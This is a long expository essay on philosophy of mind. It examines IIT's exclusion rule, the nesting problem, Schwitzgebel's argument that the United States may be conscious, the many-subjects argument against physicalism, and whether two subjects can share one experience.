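In Mørch's grid, the distant brains stop being conscious although nothing inside them has changed. Blackmon turns this into an argument that compares two systems. Suppose S is part of a conscious system T. Under the exclusion rule, S isn't conscious, because it overlaps T. Now suppose S* is an exact physical copy of S, connected to devices instead of a copy of the rest of T. The devices send S* the same signals that S receives from the rest of T, at the same times. They can follow a fixed schedule that doesn't depend on what S* does. If nothing that overlaps S* scores higher than it does, S* is conscious. S and S* have the same parts in the same states and receive the same signals, but only S* is conscious.

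For example, when the pairs are joined with a weight of 0.20, the whole network is conscious and the pair AB is not. If we copy A and B but replace C and D with two devices that play back a recording of what C and D do, the copied pair still has a φs of 0.174. No set that includes a device can have a higher φs, because the devices receive nothing from the pair. The copy of AB is therefore conscious, even though the original is not.

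In philosophy, a "zombie" is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a conscious one but has no experience. Most philosophers who discuss zombies claim only that we can conceive of them. Blackmon points out that if IIT is right, S is a zombie that could actually exist, and simple zombies very likely do exist. Under IIT, a person could become a zombie if a malicious neuroscientist built a more integrated system around her brain and kept her brain working exactly as before.

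He also concludes that if a woman knows that she is conscious and that IIT is true, she can work out that no system that includes her is more integrated than she is, without examining any of those systems. In the corresponding brain without consciousness, the same processes would lead to the same conclusion, but it would be false. Introspection would then be a poor guide to whether one is conscious, which is awkward for IIT because it starts from what introspection reveals.

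### A person minus a finger

The problem is older than IIT. Mørch recounts that Merricks raised a version of it about whole people in 1998. If a woman lost a finger, what remained would be a conscious person. But that remainder already exists before she loses the finger, with its atoms arranged in almost the same way. If consciousness depends only on how a thing's own atoms are arranged, the remainder is already conscious then, and so are countless other large parts of the woman.

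Merricks thought it plainly false that many conscious beings sat in his chair. Blackmon reports that, in a 2003 paper, Merricks pointed out that if they did, some would survive a haircut and others wouldn't, and his marriage would be polygamous. Merricks concluded that the arrangement of a thing's atoms doesn't determine whether it is conscious.

In a 2003 reply to Merricks's original argument, Theodore Sider preferred to give up the idea that consciousness is intrinsic, and held that it is maximal. Roughly, a property is maximal if large parts of a thing that has the property don't have it themselves. For example, a hedge minus one twig isn't a second hedge, although it would be a hedge if someone cut the twig off. On this account, the woman minus her finger becomes a person only when the finger is gone. The exclusion rule applies the same idea to systems in the brain, and uses a number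 to determine which candidate is conscious.

Maximality seems right for hedges because how we count them is partly up to us. It is also plausible for people, since we wouldn't count a woman and her remainder as two voters. It is less plausible for experience, because refusing to call the remainder a second person doesn't show that it feels nothing. Sider distinguished consciousness from a related property he called consciousness*, and Blackmon suggests that his own use of "consciousness" refers to consciousness*. If so, Sider's reply shows how to avoid counting too many people, but it doesn't show that there are no extra experiences.

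### Three claims that cannot all be true

Mørch argues that almost every theory of consciousness faces this problem, because three attractive claims conflict:

- Consciousness is intrinsic.
- Conscious systems don't overlap other conscious systems.
- Consciousness consists in more basic properties, such as physical ones. Mørch calls this reductionism.

The conflict arises, for example, if consciousness consists simply in having a global workspace, which broadcasts information across the brain. A brain's workspace minus one neuron is almost certainly still a workspace, so the brain contains a great many overlapping workspaces. All of them would then be conscious, and the second claim would be false. A theorist could instead require the largest workspace, but whether a workspace is the largest depends on what lies outside it, so the first claim would be false.

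There are two kinds of exception. A theory could require an exact amount of something, such as a workspace of a certain size, but then small differences between brains would leave most people unconscious. Or it could require a smallest workspace, meaning one that contains no other workspace. This property is intrinsic because it depends only on the workspace's own parts, and no smallest workspace contains another. Mørch objects that a child's consciousness grows as her brain grows, whereas the smallest workspace would usually stay the same while larger ones formed around it.

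The trilemma doesn't refute IIT, because accepting a rival theory also means giving something up. But anyone who rejects IIT merely because it makes consciousness extrinsic must accept one of the alternatives.

### Giving up one of the three

IIT's supporters can accept that consciousness is extrinsic. Mørch thinks this is more reasonable than the grid example makes it look. The idea that a distant event could immediately end someone's consciousness may seem strange because people imagine the event as a cause. But extrinsic properties can change without any signal reaching the person who has them, as when a taller person enters at the far end of a huge hall and someone at the near end immediately stops being the tallest.

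The comparison removes the worry about action at a distance, but a person can lose the title of tallest without changing at all. Losing consciousness seems to be the greatest change a person could undergo, and a supporter of the rule would have to say that this can happen without any change in the brain itself. The rule also has trouble with ties, since Jonathan Simon has objected that two overlapping systems might tie. IIT now counts neither as conscious in that case, but Mørch finds that such rules look arbitrary.

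In the 2019 paper, Mørch suggests denying reductionism. Consciousness might be a further property that a system causes, under a basic law of nature, when its integrated information is highest. An extrinsic property can cause an intrinsic one. The usual objection is that physical events already seem to have sufficient physical causes, which would leave this additional consciousness with no causal role.

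To avoid this, Mørch turns to the fusion view, which holds that physics describes only how particles behave, and that the things behaving this way are simple forms of consciousness, or something close to it. When particles come together in the right way, their simple experiences fuse into one larger experience and cease to exist separately. The larger experience then takes over their causal role. Mørch thinks IIT could supply the law that fusion happens whenever a system becomes a maximum of integrated information. Since IIT already attributes a little consciousness to very simple things, its supporters would find the fusion view easier to accept than most people would.

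Blackmon replies that this doesn't make consciousness intrinsic, because S and S* are still physical duplicates that differ in consciousness. His reply depends on the condition that a property is intrinsic only if every physical duplicate of a thing shares it. Someone who thinks consciousness is more than physical has no reason to accept that condition. On the fusion view, S and S* differ intrinsically, in a way that physics doesn't describe.

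The fusion view has a worse problem, which Mørch raises in a note. If the trillionth brain completes the grid, the law has to fuse the experiences of brains that no signal has yet reached. The comparison with the tallest person doesn't help, because fusion is a real effect that would happen at a distance. The law would also leave no trace that a physicist could find.

The remaining option is to drop the exclusion rule and let overlapping systems all be conscious, as Blackmon recommends. S and S* would then both be conscious, and joining two brains would no longer end either one's consciousness just because the whole scored higher. One drawback is that IIT's supporters would find dreamless sleep harder to explain, since a sleeping brain still has some integrated information. They could say that sleepers are dimly conscious and don't remember it, which Mørch considers coherent but somewhat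 ad hoc.

Dropping the rule also wouldn't make consciousness fully intrinsic as long as it depends on φs. A system's φs depends on the states of its neighbours, as the example of the pair AB showed. Tononi has confirmed to Mørch that a change in these background conditions can alter a system's integrated information even if the system itself stays the same.

Blackmon compares integrated information to weight, which depends on an object's mass and the gravity around it. The mass stays the same wherever the object is. He proposes that IIT's supporters look for a similar property, one that belongs to the system alone and determines its integrated information under each background condition. Nobody has yet shown that such a property would be a good candidate for consciousness. If it were, it would presumably belong to a vast number of overlapping systems in every human head.

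## Theories without that rule: conscious systems inside conscious systems

Most theories of consciousness have no equivalent of IIT's exclusion rule. Under some of their criteria, any system that contains a qualifying system also qualifies. Suppose a brain meets such a criterion and a surgeon connects it to 20 extra neurons. The brain still qualifies on its own, and so does the brain combined with any subset of the extra neurons, which makes 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, qualifying systems. To avoid the conclusion that one head contains over a million conscious subjects, a theorist must either disqualify nearly all of these systems or explain why they count as one subject.

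### Putnam's clause

In *The Nature of Mental States* (1967), the philosopher Hilary Putnam proposed that being in pain is a functional state of a whole organism. He describes an organism's functional organisation with a table, which gives the probabilities of the organism's next state and movements for every combination of inner state and sensory inputs. On this view, an organism can feel pain if a table of the right kind describes it. Putnam didn't specify the kind exactly, but he expected it to include something like preferences, an ability to learn from experience, and sensors that normally signal damage to the body.

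Putnam then added the condition that no organism that can feel pain divides into parts that each have this kind of organisation. His only argument for it was that he wanted to stop a swarm of bees from counting as a single thing in pain. Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, objects that Putnam never explains why it is absurd to think that actual swarms feel pain, let alone whatever bees might evolve into.

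If two brains are joined and each keeps its own organisation, the clause implies that the individual brains can feel pain but the whole can't. This holds however many fibres run between them.

The philosopher Ned Block objected to the clause by imagining conscious organisms small enough to fit inside a brain. Suppose they enter your brain and each one decides to do the job of a neuron. Your behaviour doesn't change, and you go on reporting that you are conscious, but under Putnam's clause you can no longer feel pain. A single organism might be enough, because you could then be divided into two parts that can each feel pain, the organism and, presumably, the rest of you. A stricter clause, under which one qualifying part disqualifies the whole, would be even worse. All of a woman except one finger probably has the right organisation, so the whole woman couldn't feel pain.

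### Block's nation

Block's best-known example, from *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), is an argument against functionalism in which a nation takes the place of a brain. Barnett (2008) summarises it in *The Simplicity Intuition and Its Hidden Influence on Philosophy of Mind*. A human body has radios connected to its nerves instead of a brain. The radios exchange signals with the citizens of China, and a satellite displays symbols that all of them can see. Each citizen is told to send a certain signal back to the body if a certain symbol is up and certain signals arrive. Together, the citizens go through the same functional states as an ordinary brain. It seems absurd that the nation itself might feel anything, and Block concluded that having the right functional states isn't sufficient for consciousness.

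Philosophers often retell the story with each citizen playing the role of one neuron, so that the nation and the brain have the same causal graph at the grain of neurons. Anyone who accepts causal-graph invariance then has to accept that the nation has its own experience in addition to those of its citizens.

Barnett asks why it seems absurd that the nation could be conscious. It seems just as absurd that a pair of people could feel something beyond what each of them feels, and the same goes for a pair of carrots or neurons. Carrots presumably aren't conscious, so a dislike of nesting conscious systems can't be the whole explanation. Barnett thinks that our everyday idea of a conscious being is the idea of something simple, with no parts, though he doesn't claim that this idea is correct. If he is right about the source of the reaction, people who believe that a brain is conscious have already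 rejected the idea behind it, so the reaction gives them little reason to deny that the nation is conscious.

### Is the United States conscious?

Block used a group to argue against functionalism. Schwitzgebel argues instead that materialists should accept that some groups are conscious. By materialism he means the view that you are conscious because the matter you consist of has the right organisation. His argument has five steps:

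1. Materialists should think that rabbits are conscious, because rabbits are biologically a lot like us.
2. They should think that aliens who behave much as we do would be conscious, even if their bodies worked quite differently. Denying this would be prejudice in favour of life on Earth.
3. Some possible aliens of this kind are scattered in space or have whole animals as parts, so a group can be conscious.
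4. Rabbits are conscious without being very intelligent, so a group doesn't have to be very intelligent either.
5. The United States is a group of the relevant kind.

He supports the third step with two invented species. A supersquid's brain is spread over a thousand tentacles, which communicate by light. It can detach its tentacles and send them off to hunt without interrupting its thinking. Antheads look like woolly mammoths, but each has ten million insects in its head and hump instead of neurons. Antheads appreciate Shakespeare's plays, although no single insect has heard of him. They also hold jobs, marry and make friends with people on Earth.

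Schwitzgebel then connects the two species by imagining a rabbit-like relative of the supersquid whose limbs slowly evolve to feed and look after themselves, until the central body does little except produce new limbs. The limbs eventually move into a walking hive that looks like a mammoth. A single animal has evolved into a colony, with no obvious point at which the individual became a group.

The fifth step is the most doubtful. Schwitzgebel (2012) summarised the argument earlier in *New Paper in Draft*, where he mentions that the United States has internal representations that respond to its surroundings, and that it reports on and criticises itself in complex language. He answers the objection that a country isn't an organism by saying that an android or a brain in a vat might not be one either, and that it's unclear why reproduction should matter to consciousness.

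Chalmers raised a harder objection, that the country's abilities may come almost entirely from individual Americans rather than from the relations between them. Schwitzgebel answers that much the same is true of people if global workspace theory is right, because specialised subsystems do most of the brain's work before the workspace broadcasts the results. This shows that having clever parts doesn't disqualify a system from being conscious, but not that the relations between Americans contribute enough to make the country conscious.

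Schwitzgebel concludes that the United States is probably conscious if materialism is true. In 2012, he left open whether readers should accept this, reject materialism, look for a way to keep materialism without the conclusion, or lose confidence in this style of metaphysics.

He has since generalised the difficulty as the nesting problem. Whenever an animal meets a criterion that is supposed to be sufficient for consciousness, some of its subsystems may meet it too, and so may some of the groups it belongs to. The gut, for instance, has around half a billion neurons, and a company takes in information, monitors itself and acts. Adding a threshold to the criterion might exclude these systems, but someone would have to explain why the threshold lies at that point.

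### Kammerer's restricted rule

Kammerer (2015), in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States Is Probably Conscious*, proposes a rule against nesting that applies only in certain cases. Suppose a whole has an organisation that would normally give it some conscious state. Under Kammerer's rule, it lacks that state if two conditions hold:

- Some part of the whole plays a role that requires the part to have conscious thoughts or feelings about the whole.
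- The whole would lose the organisation if no part played such a role.

Americans think about the United States when they vote, pay taxes or join its army. If they didn't know they belonged to a country, the country couldn't behave in the complex ways that Schwitzgebel describes. Both conditions hold, so the country isn't conscious. The antheads are still conscious, because their insects have no thoughts about the whole animal. You would also remain conscious if Block's tiny organisms did the work of your neurons, since an ordinary neuron can do the same work without thinking about anything.

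The rule applies to one conscious state at a time. Suppose the tiny organisms are brilliant mathematicians and make you talk about a theorem that no human could understand. You have no conscious thoughts about the theorem as long as your talk depends on their continued efforts, but you still hear your own voice and feel your feet on the floor.

Kammerer defends the rule as a form of Occam's razor. We shouldn't call a thing conscious if somebody else's mental states can explain its behaviour. Nobody thinks a puppet is conscious, for example, because the puppeteer's mental states explain its movements.

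Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, replies that he hasn't encountered a better defence of a rule against nesting, but he has three concerns. One is that the rule still allows some groups of people to be conscious, which was his main point. It might even allow the United States to be conscious. By "the United States" he means the people and perhaps their computers and roads, but not the land, and Americans who think about their country may not be thinking about that.

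Another concern is what it means for a role to "require" thoughts about the whole. Schwitzgebel imagines Leo, who handles video from a stretch of ocean trench for a conscious group. On Monday he has never heard of the group. On Tuesday he learns about it and carries on as before. On Wednesday he is depressed and nearly stops, but keeps going because the group would otherwise lose sight of the trench. On Thursday he feels better. If Leo's work required thoughts about the group only on Wednesday, the group stopped seeing the trench that day and started again on Thursday, even though the video went through the same way all week.

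Kammerer could reply that the work never required those thoughts, since Leo managed without them on Monday. But reading "require" that strictly would make the rule useless. We could imagine replacing every American with an unconscious stand-in that behaves identically, and Kammerer's own view allows for such stand-ins. On that reading, no role in the country would require conscious thoughts about the country.

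The last concern is that Occam's razor may rule out too much. In principle, someone could explain everything a person does by describing her cells, but that isn't a reason to deny that she is conscious. Sometimes the group-level explanation is also simpler. For example, an army might land at a certain beach because that beach offers the clearest route to the capital, and an explanation in terms of every private's motives would be far longer.

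The rule does little to settle what happens when nerve fibres join two brains. The fibres could carry signals between them without either person thinking about the pair, so both brains and the whole they form could all be conscious.

### A workspace minus one neuron

A similar difficulty arises for every human brain, not just for exotic possibilities like conscious countries. In 1980 the philosopher Peter Unger described the problem of the many for ordinary objects. Because a cloud has no sharp edge, many collections of droplets, differing only slightly at the edges, are equally good candidates for being the cloud. So there seem to be either very many clouds or none.

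Cutter's *The Many-Subjects Argument against Physicalism* applies the problem to consciousness, as Unger and Jonathan Simon did earlier. Physicalism here is roughly what Schwitzgebel calls materialism. If a brain is conscious because of its physical organisation, the part of it that leaves out one neuron is presumably conscious too. Someone might object that this part depends on signals from the excluded neuron. Cutter answers with a duplicate like Blackmon's, a similar part in a vat, with a computer making up for the neuron's absence. If physicalism is true, the part in the vat is presumably conscious, and the part in an ordinary head is intrinsically just like it.

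How many candidates are there? Suppose a global workspace has n neurons and would still be a workspace without any k of them. Then every set that leaves out k neurons or fewer qualifies. There is one way to leave out none, n ways to leave out one, and n(n − 1)/2 ways to leave out two. In general, the number of qualifying systems inside the workspace is

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, k)

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i neurons out of n. For a workspace of a million neurons, the totals are:

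| Neurons the workspace can spare (k) | Qualifying systems |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1,000,001 |
| 2 | 500,000,500,001 |
| 3 | about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ |
| 10 | about 2.8 × 10⁵³ |

If the workspace can spare one neuron in a thousand, the total has more than 3,400 digits.

Suppose two such workspaces merge into one of two million neurons, which can also lose any ten and still qualify. The merged workspace then contains about 512 times as many qualifying systems as the two separate workspaces did together, because the number of ways to choose ten neurons grows roughly with the tenth power of the workspace's size. These are counts of systems, not necessarily of subjects.

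Cutter thinks physicalists have no good way to avoid counting all the candidates as conscious. He argues that a tiny physical difference can't by itself be the difference between having vivid experience and having none, even though it can cause a huge change. So if one candidate is conscious, those that differ from it only slightly are too. Since there is obviously only one subject in your chair, he concludes that physicalism is false.

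A dualist, who thinks consciousness is something over and above the physical, can suppose that the laws connecting brains with experience produce one subject for each group of candidates. In Unger's version, the subject is immaterial and all the candidates sustain it together. Simon considers laws that prevent subjects from lying too close together. Cutter suggests that a law might select one candidate at random.

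These laws would serve the same purpose as the exclusion rule, and nobody has worked them out in detail. Joining two brains may merge two groups of candidates into one. Dualists would need a law that determines when the second subject disappears, so on this question they are no better off than physicalists.

### Accepting the crowd or choosing the largest

A physicalist could accept that every head contains many subjects. Their experiences would be almost identical, and they would all speak with the same mouth. Introspection couldn't be evidence against this because, as Blackmon argues, each subject would find only itself.

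Accepting that there are many subjects has serious drawbacks, though. Cutter is more certain that there is only one subject in your chair than that any philosophical argument to the contrary has true premises. He also mentions Eric Olson's argument that, if there were many, none of them could know which one it was. And bigger people would probably contain far more subjects than smaller ones, which would matter a great deal if each subject's pain counted separately.

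Alternatively, only the largest qualifying system might be conscious, which is Sider's view that consciousness is maximal. The workspace minus one neuron would then not be conscious. Cutter calls this reply "a wretched subterfuge", because the smaller system is still intrinsically just like someone in terrible pain, and refusing to call it conscious doesn't make its condition any better.

The reply also works badly for groups. If a system that meets a criterion still meets it when anything else is added, the largest system that meets it is the entire universe, so nothing smaller would be conscious. A more demanding criterion avoids this result, but if Schwitzgebel is right that the United States meets the usual criteria, the country would be conscious and Americans would not. Putnam's clause has the opposite effect, disqualifying the country and leaving its citizens conscious. A rule that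 gives the right answer for both neurons and countries would have to favour the larger system in one case and the smaller in the other. IIT's rule can do that because it compares systems by a score instead of by size.

### Counting near-duplicates as one

Most people would count a cloud and the same cloud minus a droplet as one cloud, and we could count subjects in the same way. This seems sensible for the million and one workspaces in one head, but it is harder to apply when two brains are joined.

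Suppose a system that meets the criterion still meets it after more neurons are added. We could then start with brain A, add B's neurons one at a time until the system includes both brains, and remove A's neurons one at a time until only B is left. Every system in this series contains a whole brain, so each meets the criterion, and each is nearly a duplicate of the next. If near-duplicates were always the same subject, A and B would be the same subject, even if only a single fibre connected them. A defender of this reply has to say that a chain of near-duplicates can begin and end with different subjects, and then it is unclear how many subjects the series contains.

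Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole Number*, do better by counting experiences instead of pieces of matter. They define a subject as a bundle of experiences that are all unified with one another. They then imagine two aliens who share a tiny piece of brain tissue. Each has a million experiences of its own, and they share one more, the faint sound of a distant motor. This is plausibly two subjects. In a second case, the aliens share a million experiences, and the only others are of a green dot at the far left and a red dot at the far right, which are not unified with each other. This is plausibly one subject, with a very slight split. If the aliens' brains slowly fuse, the first case turns into the second, and somewhere in the middle there is neither clearly one subject nor clearly two.

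Cutter gives a reason to doubt that counting experiences instead of subjects gives a lower number. If a pain is a complicated event in the brain, as a physicalist might say, then that event minus the movement of one particle would seem to be a pain too. There would then be as many pains as there are candidates to feel them.

### Indeterminate numbers of subjects

Schwitzgebel and Nelson argue that the number of subjects sometimes isn't a definite whole number. In global workspace theory, for example, a workspace might send information to 85% of the brain's other processes, or send some of it to one cluster and some to another. The theory doesn't determine exactly when one workspace with patchy coverage becomes two.

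They also use a case from the philosopher Luke Roelofs, in which someone joins two conscious brains one neural connection at a time until there is a single subject. Either the number of subjects never changes, there were never any subjects, the number changes suddenly at one connection, or it changes gradually. Schwitzgebel and Nelson set aside the first two possibilities because those appeal only to people with radical views about consciousness. They find a sudden change hard to believe, because a single connection makes almost no difference to how the brains work. That leaves a gradual change, with a period in the middle when the number of subjects is indeterminate or between one and two.

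They also describe a more complicated case, in which an AI system in orbit has 200 robot bodies on a planet, each with its own processor. With dense enough connections, there is plausibly one subject, and with sparse ones there are 200 or 201. If the connections are in between, saying there are 101 subjects would be misleading, because the situation is nothing like a room with 101 people in it.

Many people find partly unified experiences inconceivable. If you try to imagine the taste of cake and the warmth of tea as only partly unified, you will probably imagine either a single experience with a faint taste in it or two separate experiences. Schwitzgebel and Nelson reply that this exercise is unfair because it requires you to fit experiences that aren't fully unified into one unified act of imagination. You can't imagine your neighbour's headache and your own toothache as a single experience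 either, but both can exist.

Cutter objects to a different kind of indeterminacy. Some physicalists hold that only one candidate in your head is conscious, but that it is indeterminate which one. If you were in agony, it would then be indeterminate, for each candidate, whether it was in agony or felt nothing, and Cutter finds this impossible to believe. His objection has less force against indeterminacy in joined brains, because halfway through the joining every experience could be definitely conscious, and it would be indeterminate only which experiences belong together.

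Even there, a drawback of accepting indeterminacy is that question 3, about how many subjects there are, may have no answer for some joined brains. There is also no agreed way to describe such cases more precisely than with a rough range.

Indeterminacy helps much less with the many overlapping workspaces in a single head. A workspace minus one neuron still clearly meets the criterion, and so do the other 999,999 that each leave out a different neuron. To count all of these as one subject, Schwitzgebel and Nelson would also have to claim that they have the very same experiences, not just experiences that are exactly alike.

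## Whether two subjects can share one experience

Two people with toothache normally have two toothaches, even if the aches feel the same. But a physicalist who wants to treat the overlapping workspaces in one head as a single subject has to say that they all have the very same experiences. Mørch argues that subjects can't share experiences. If that is right, no conscious system can overlap another, even if a theory's criterion implies otherwise.

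### One experience or two similar ones

Two subjects share an experience when there is one experience and both of them have it. Similarly, neighbouring houses share a wall when a single wall belongs to both, but not when each has its own matching side wall.

Suppose surgeons connect Ann's brain to Ben's so that Ben feels an ache whenever Ann's tooth hurts. Ann's ache might cause a second, similar ache in Ben's brain. Or the two brains might share the tissue where the ache occurs, so that Ann and Ben feel a single ache. It would be hard to tell which had happened, because in either case both people would wince, and cutting the connection would leave Ann in pain and Ben without it.

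*Counting subjects* (Gottlieb and Fischer, 2024) uses a statue to explain another, harmless kind of sharing. Michelangelo's David is over six feet tall only because the marble it consists of is. Similarly, an animal might have an experience only because something inside it, such as its brain, has that experience. The animal and the brain both have the experience in a sense, but there is only one subject. The disputed kind of sharing requires two subjects that each have the experience in their own right.

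### A contradiction with three experiences

Experiences are unified if there is something it is like to have them together, beyond what it is like to have each one. Someone with a sore knee who drinks coffee while listening to rain has three unified experiences: the taste of coffee (A), the sound of rain (B) and the ache in the knee (C).

According to a view associated with David Hume, a subject is nothing more than a bundle of experiences that are unified with one another. A supporter of this view has to say which bundles are subjects. If A and B are unified with each other and also with C, it seems that the subject has all three, and that A and B are only part of what it experiences. Mørch therefore defines a subject as a set of experiences that meets two conditions:

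1. The experiences in the set are all unified with one another.
2. None of them is unified with any experience outside the set.

If ABC is a subject, then A and B are unified with C. But if AB is also a subject, A and B are not unified with C. These can't both be true, so a subject that has all three experiences can't contain a subject that has only A and B. The definition also rules out subjects that overlap without one containing the other. If AB and BC were both subjects, B would be both unified and not unified with C.

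Mørch takes this argument from Miller's *Can Subjects Be Proper Parts of Subjects?* (2017), which calls a set of experiences "bounded" if it meets both conditions. Miller finds the idea in William James, who described the gaps between different people's thoughts as "the most absolute breaches in nature". Such a gap can't exist within one person's unified experience. Miller argues against cosmopsychism, the view that the universe as a whole is conscious and our minds derive from its mind, but the argument doesn't depend on the size of the subjects, so it also applies to a pair of joined brains. If the pair has one unified experience that includes all of Ann's and Ben's experiences, then Ann and Ben are no longer subjects.

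Mørch offers the argument as a better defence of IIT's exclusion rule, but it doesn't depend on anything else in IIT. If it works, global workspace theory and most other theories need a similar rule. Mørch begins with the introspective observation that no part of a person's experience seems to have the same kind of border as the whole. Sights differ in quality from sounds, for instance, but they aren't closed off from them as your experiences are from mine. The argument doesn't rely on introspection alone, because the contradiction is meant to show that this holds for every possible experience, including those of subjects who can't report them.

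### If a subject is distinct from its experiences

On a view associated with René Descartes, a subject is distinct from the experiences it has. It may contain them, or they may be states of it. Mørch accepts that the contradiction doesn't arise on this view. Experiences A and B could belong both to a subject that also has C and to another that doesn't. This fits Blackmon's point that introspection can't reveal an overlapping subject.

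Mørch's case against the Cartesian view starts with Hume's claim that when we look inward we find experiences but never a separate thing that has them. Kant's followers answer that we must suppose there is one to explain why our experiences are unified. Mørch replies that a relation of unity between the experiences explains this just as well. A separate subject is then an unnecessary new kind of thing, and giving one experience two such subjects adds a second unnecessary thing of that kind. This is consistent with Mørch's rejection of the parsimony argument for IIT's rule, because on the Cartesian view a second subject isn't simply part of the first.

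Still, parsimony is a much weaker objection than a contradiction, and it is especially weak when someone joins two existing subjects. We have good reason to believe in Ann and Ben before the operation, so anyone who claims that one or both of them disappear must also explain why, and can't do so just by pointing out that fewer subjects would be simpler.

### Letting every unified set be a subject

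A supporter of Hume's view can avoid the contradiction by dropping the condition that a subject's experiences aren't unified with anything else. AB is then a subject because A is unified with B, even though both are also unified with C. Luke Roelofs has defended this reply at length, and the earlier *Combining Minds* (Roelofs 2015) argues that one experience can have several subjects. Experience would still be private, but in a weaker sense that allows a whole to share the experiences of its parts.

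The reply implies that there are a great many subjects. Three unified experiences would make seven (A, B, C, AB, AC, BC and ABC), and ten would make 1,023. Your visual experience would be a subject, and so would your hunger together with one of the sounds you hear. Roelofs noted in 2015 that people often think of a visual experience as part of a larger experience, but nobody assumes that there is a subject who has only the visual part. According to Mørch, Roelofs later answered that these sets of experiences are subjects only in the minimal sense of having a point of view, and that a person also needs a coherent psychology, which most of the sets lack.

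Mørch objects that we can easily conceive of a person's visual experience having no subject of its own, since it is unified with the rest of the person's experience. But we can't conceive of a unified set of experiences having no subject if the set isn't unified with anything else. So the condition that Roelofs drops, that the set be unified with nothing outside it, seems to matter.

This shows at most that every bounded set is a subject, not that only bounded sets are. If Hume's view is correct, it is also unclear how much the two disagree about. They can agree about which experiences occur and which are unified. If a subject is nothing more than experiences and the unity among them, whether AB is a subject may be partly a question of how to use the word "subject".

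Roelofs's blog post *Composite Subjectivity and Psychological Conflict* makes a more selective proposal. If a set of mental states is unified enough to count as a subject by a low standard, and smaller sets within it meet a higher standard, it recommends treating the smaller sets as subjects within the larger one. If Ann's and Ben's brains were loosely connected, the pair might meet the low standard while Ann and Ben each met the higher one. There would then be three subjects instead of an enormous number. But the proposal relies on a kind of unity that comes in degrees, and it isn't obvious that having two experiences together is a matter of degree.

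### Unity for one subject but not for another

Miller prefers to keep both conditions and change what unity means. Experiences would be unified only relative to a particular subject, when there is something it is like for that subject to have them together. In the example, A, B and C are all unified for the larger subject. Only A and B are unified for the smaller one, because it doesn't have C. The contradiction disappears because A and C can be unified for the larger subject without being unified for the smaller one.

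Miller argues that we believed this all along. We think of unity as unity for someone, and we don't expect Ann to feel her headache as unified with a stranger's. The proposal requires only one relation between A and B, and both subjects experience it.

However, this seems to help only people who hold the Cartesian view. Miller suspects that it isn't available to someone who identifies subjects with experiences, and Mørch makes the same objection. On Hume's view, the facts about unity are supposed to determine which subjects there are. But if unity is always unity for a subject, we first need to know which subjects there are.

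If a supporter of Hume's view treated any set of experiences as a candidate subject, Miller's proposal would give the same results as Roelofs's. A set has only the experiences in it, so no experience outside a set could be unified with its members for that set. Every unified set would therefore count as bounded.

Mørch rejects the alternative that there are two kinds of unity, one that joins A, B and C in the larger subject and another that joins A and B in the smaller. Mørch argues that we know of only one kind, the kind we find in our own experience, and can't imagine another. If the second relation were exactly like the first and joined the same two experiences, we would have no reason to think it was a different relation.

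Miller also considers subjects whose experiences aren't unified. If Ann and Ben stay bounded after the operation, the pair could still be a subject of this kind, but there would be nothing it is like to have Ann's and Ben's experiences together. Miller rejects the idea partly because nobody can imagine being such a subject. That reason isn't decisive, and Miller notes that the philosophers Tim Bayne and Barry Dainton distrust imagination as a test of what is possible. But it is hard to see what calling the pair a subject would add to saying that there are two people.

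### Partial unity

The examples so far have assumed that all three experiences are unified with one another. In partial unity, A is unified with B and B with C, but A isn't unified with C. Somebody experiences the coffee together with the rain, and somebody experiences the rain together with the ache, but nobody experiences the coffee together with the ache.

Schwitzgebel and Nelson give the example of two aliens who share only one experience, the faint sound of a motor. That experience is unified with all of the first alien's other experiences and with all of the second's, but the first alien's other experiences aren't unified with the second's.

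The meaning of "unified" does not obviously rule out partial unity. Gottlieb and Fischer say that every experience is unified with itself and that unity is symmetrical, so if A is unified with B, then B is unified with A. Partial unity is compatible with both principles and conflicts only with transitivity, the principle that if A is unified with B and B with C, then A is unified with C.

Under Mørch's definition, a partially unified set contains no subjects. AB isn't a subject because B is also unified with C, and ABC isn't one because A and C aren't unified. This is odd, since there is something it is like to have A and B together. A supporter of partial unity can avoid this result by weakening the second condition to require only that no outside experience is unified with every member of the set. AB then counts as a subject, because C is unified with B but not with A.

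| Definition of a subject | Subjects if A, B and C are all unified | Subjects if A and C are not unified |
|---|---|---|
| All members unified, and none unified with anything outside (Mørch) | ABC | none |
| All members unified (Roelofs) | A, B, C, AB, AC, BC, ABC | A, B, C, AB, BC |
| All members unified, and nothing outside unified with all of them | ABC | AB, BC |

Under the weaker condition, AB and BC are two subjects that share the experience B without contradiction. When unity is transitive, the weaker condition is equivalent to Mørch's. Her argument therefore rules out this kind of overlap only if unity has to be transitive, and she gives no separate argument that it does. As Schwitzgebel and Nelson argue, failing to imagine partial unity isn't good evidence against it.

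Partial unity still doesn't allow one subject to be nested inside another. Under the weaker condition, AB can't be a subject if ABC is one, because C is then unified with both A and B. So Ann and Ben could share some experiences and remain two subjects, but there couldn't also be a third subject that had all the experiences of both. The weaker condition is also awkward when the overlap is nearly complete, because it implies that there are two subjects in the case that Schwitzgebel and Nelson describe as one subject with a very slight split.

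### Whether an experience changes with its company

The philosopher Pierfrancesco Basile gives a different argument against sharing, which Mørch summarises. It starts from phenomenal holism, the claim that what an experience is like depends on the experiences that accompany it. According to Basile, coffee doesn't taste quite the same in Naples as in Edinburgh, because everything else one is experiencing affects the taste.

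Basile adds that an experience has no hidden nature beyond what it is like, so two tastes that seem at all different are different tastes. Suppose one subject experiences the coffee with the rain, and a larger subject experiences the coffee with the rain and the aching knee. Because the coffee is accompanied by different experiences in each case, it should taste slightly different to the two subjects. Then there are two tastes, and the subjects don't share one.

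This argument doesn't depend on Hume's view of subjects, so it would also rule out sharing between two Cartesian subjects. But Basile needs a very strong form of holism, in which every difference in a person's experience, however small or irrelevant, alters everything else in it. It isn't enough that a loud noise may well spoil the taste of coffee. Mørch calls the argument powerful but doesn't rely on it, because several philosophers have doubted that holism holds so strongly. Dainton, for example, defends a different kind of holism that doesn't clearly support Basile's conclusion.

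Roelofs and the philosopher Philip Goff reply that two subjects could share an experience even if strong holism is true. The ache could affect the taste of the coffee for both subjects, even though only the larger one feels the ache. There would be one taste, shaped by every experience it is unified with, and the smaller subject would have that taste without having all the experiences that shaped it. In Basile's example, a small subject inside a tourist could taste the coffee as it tastes in Naples without seeing or hearing the city.

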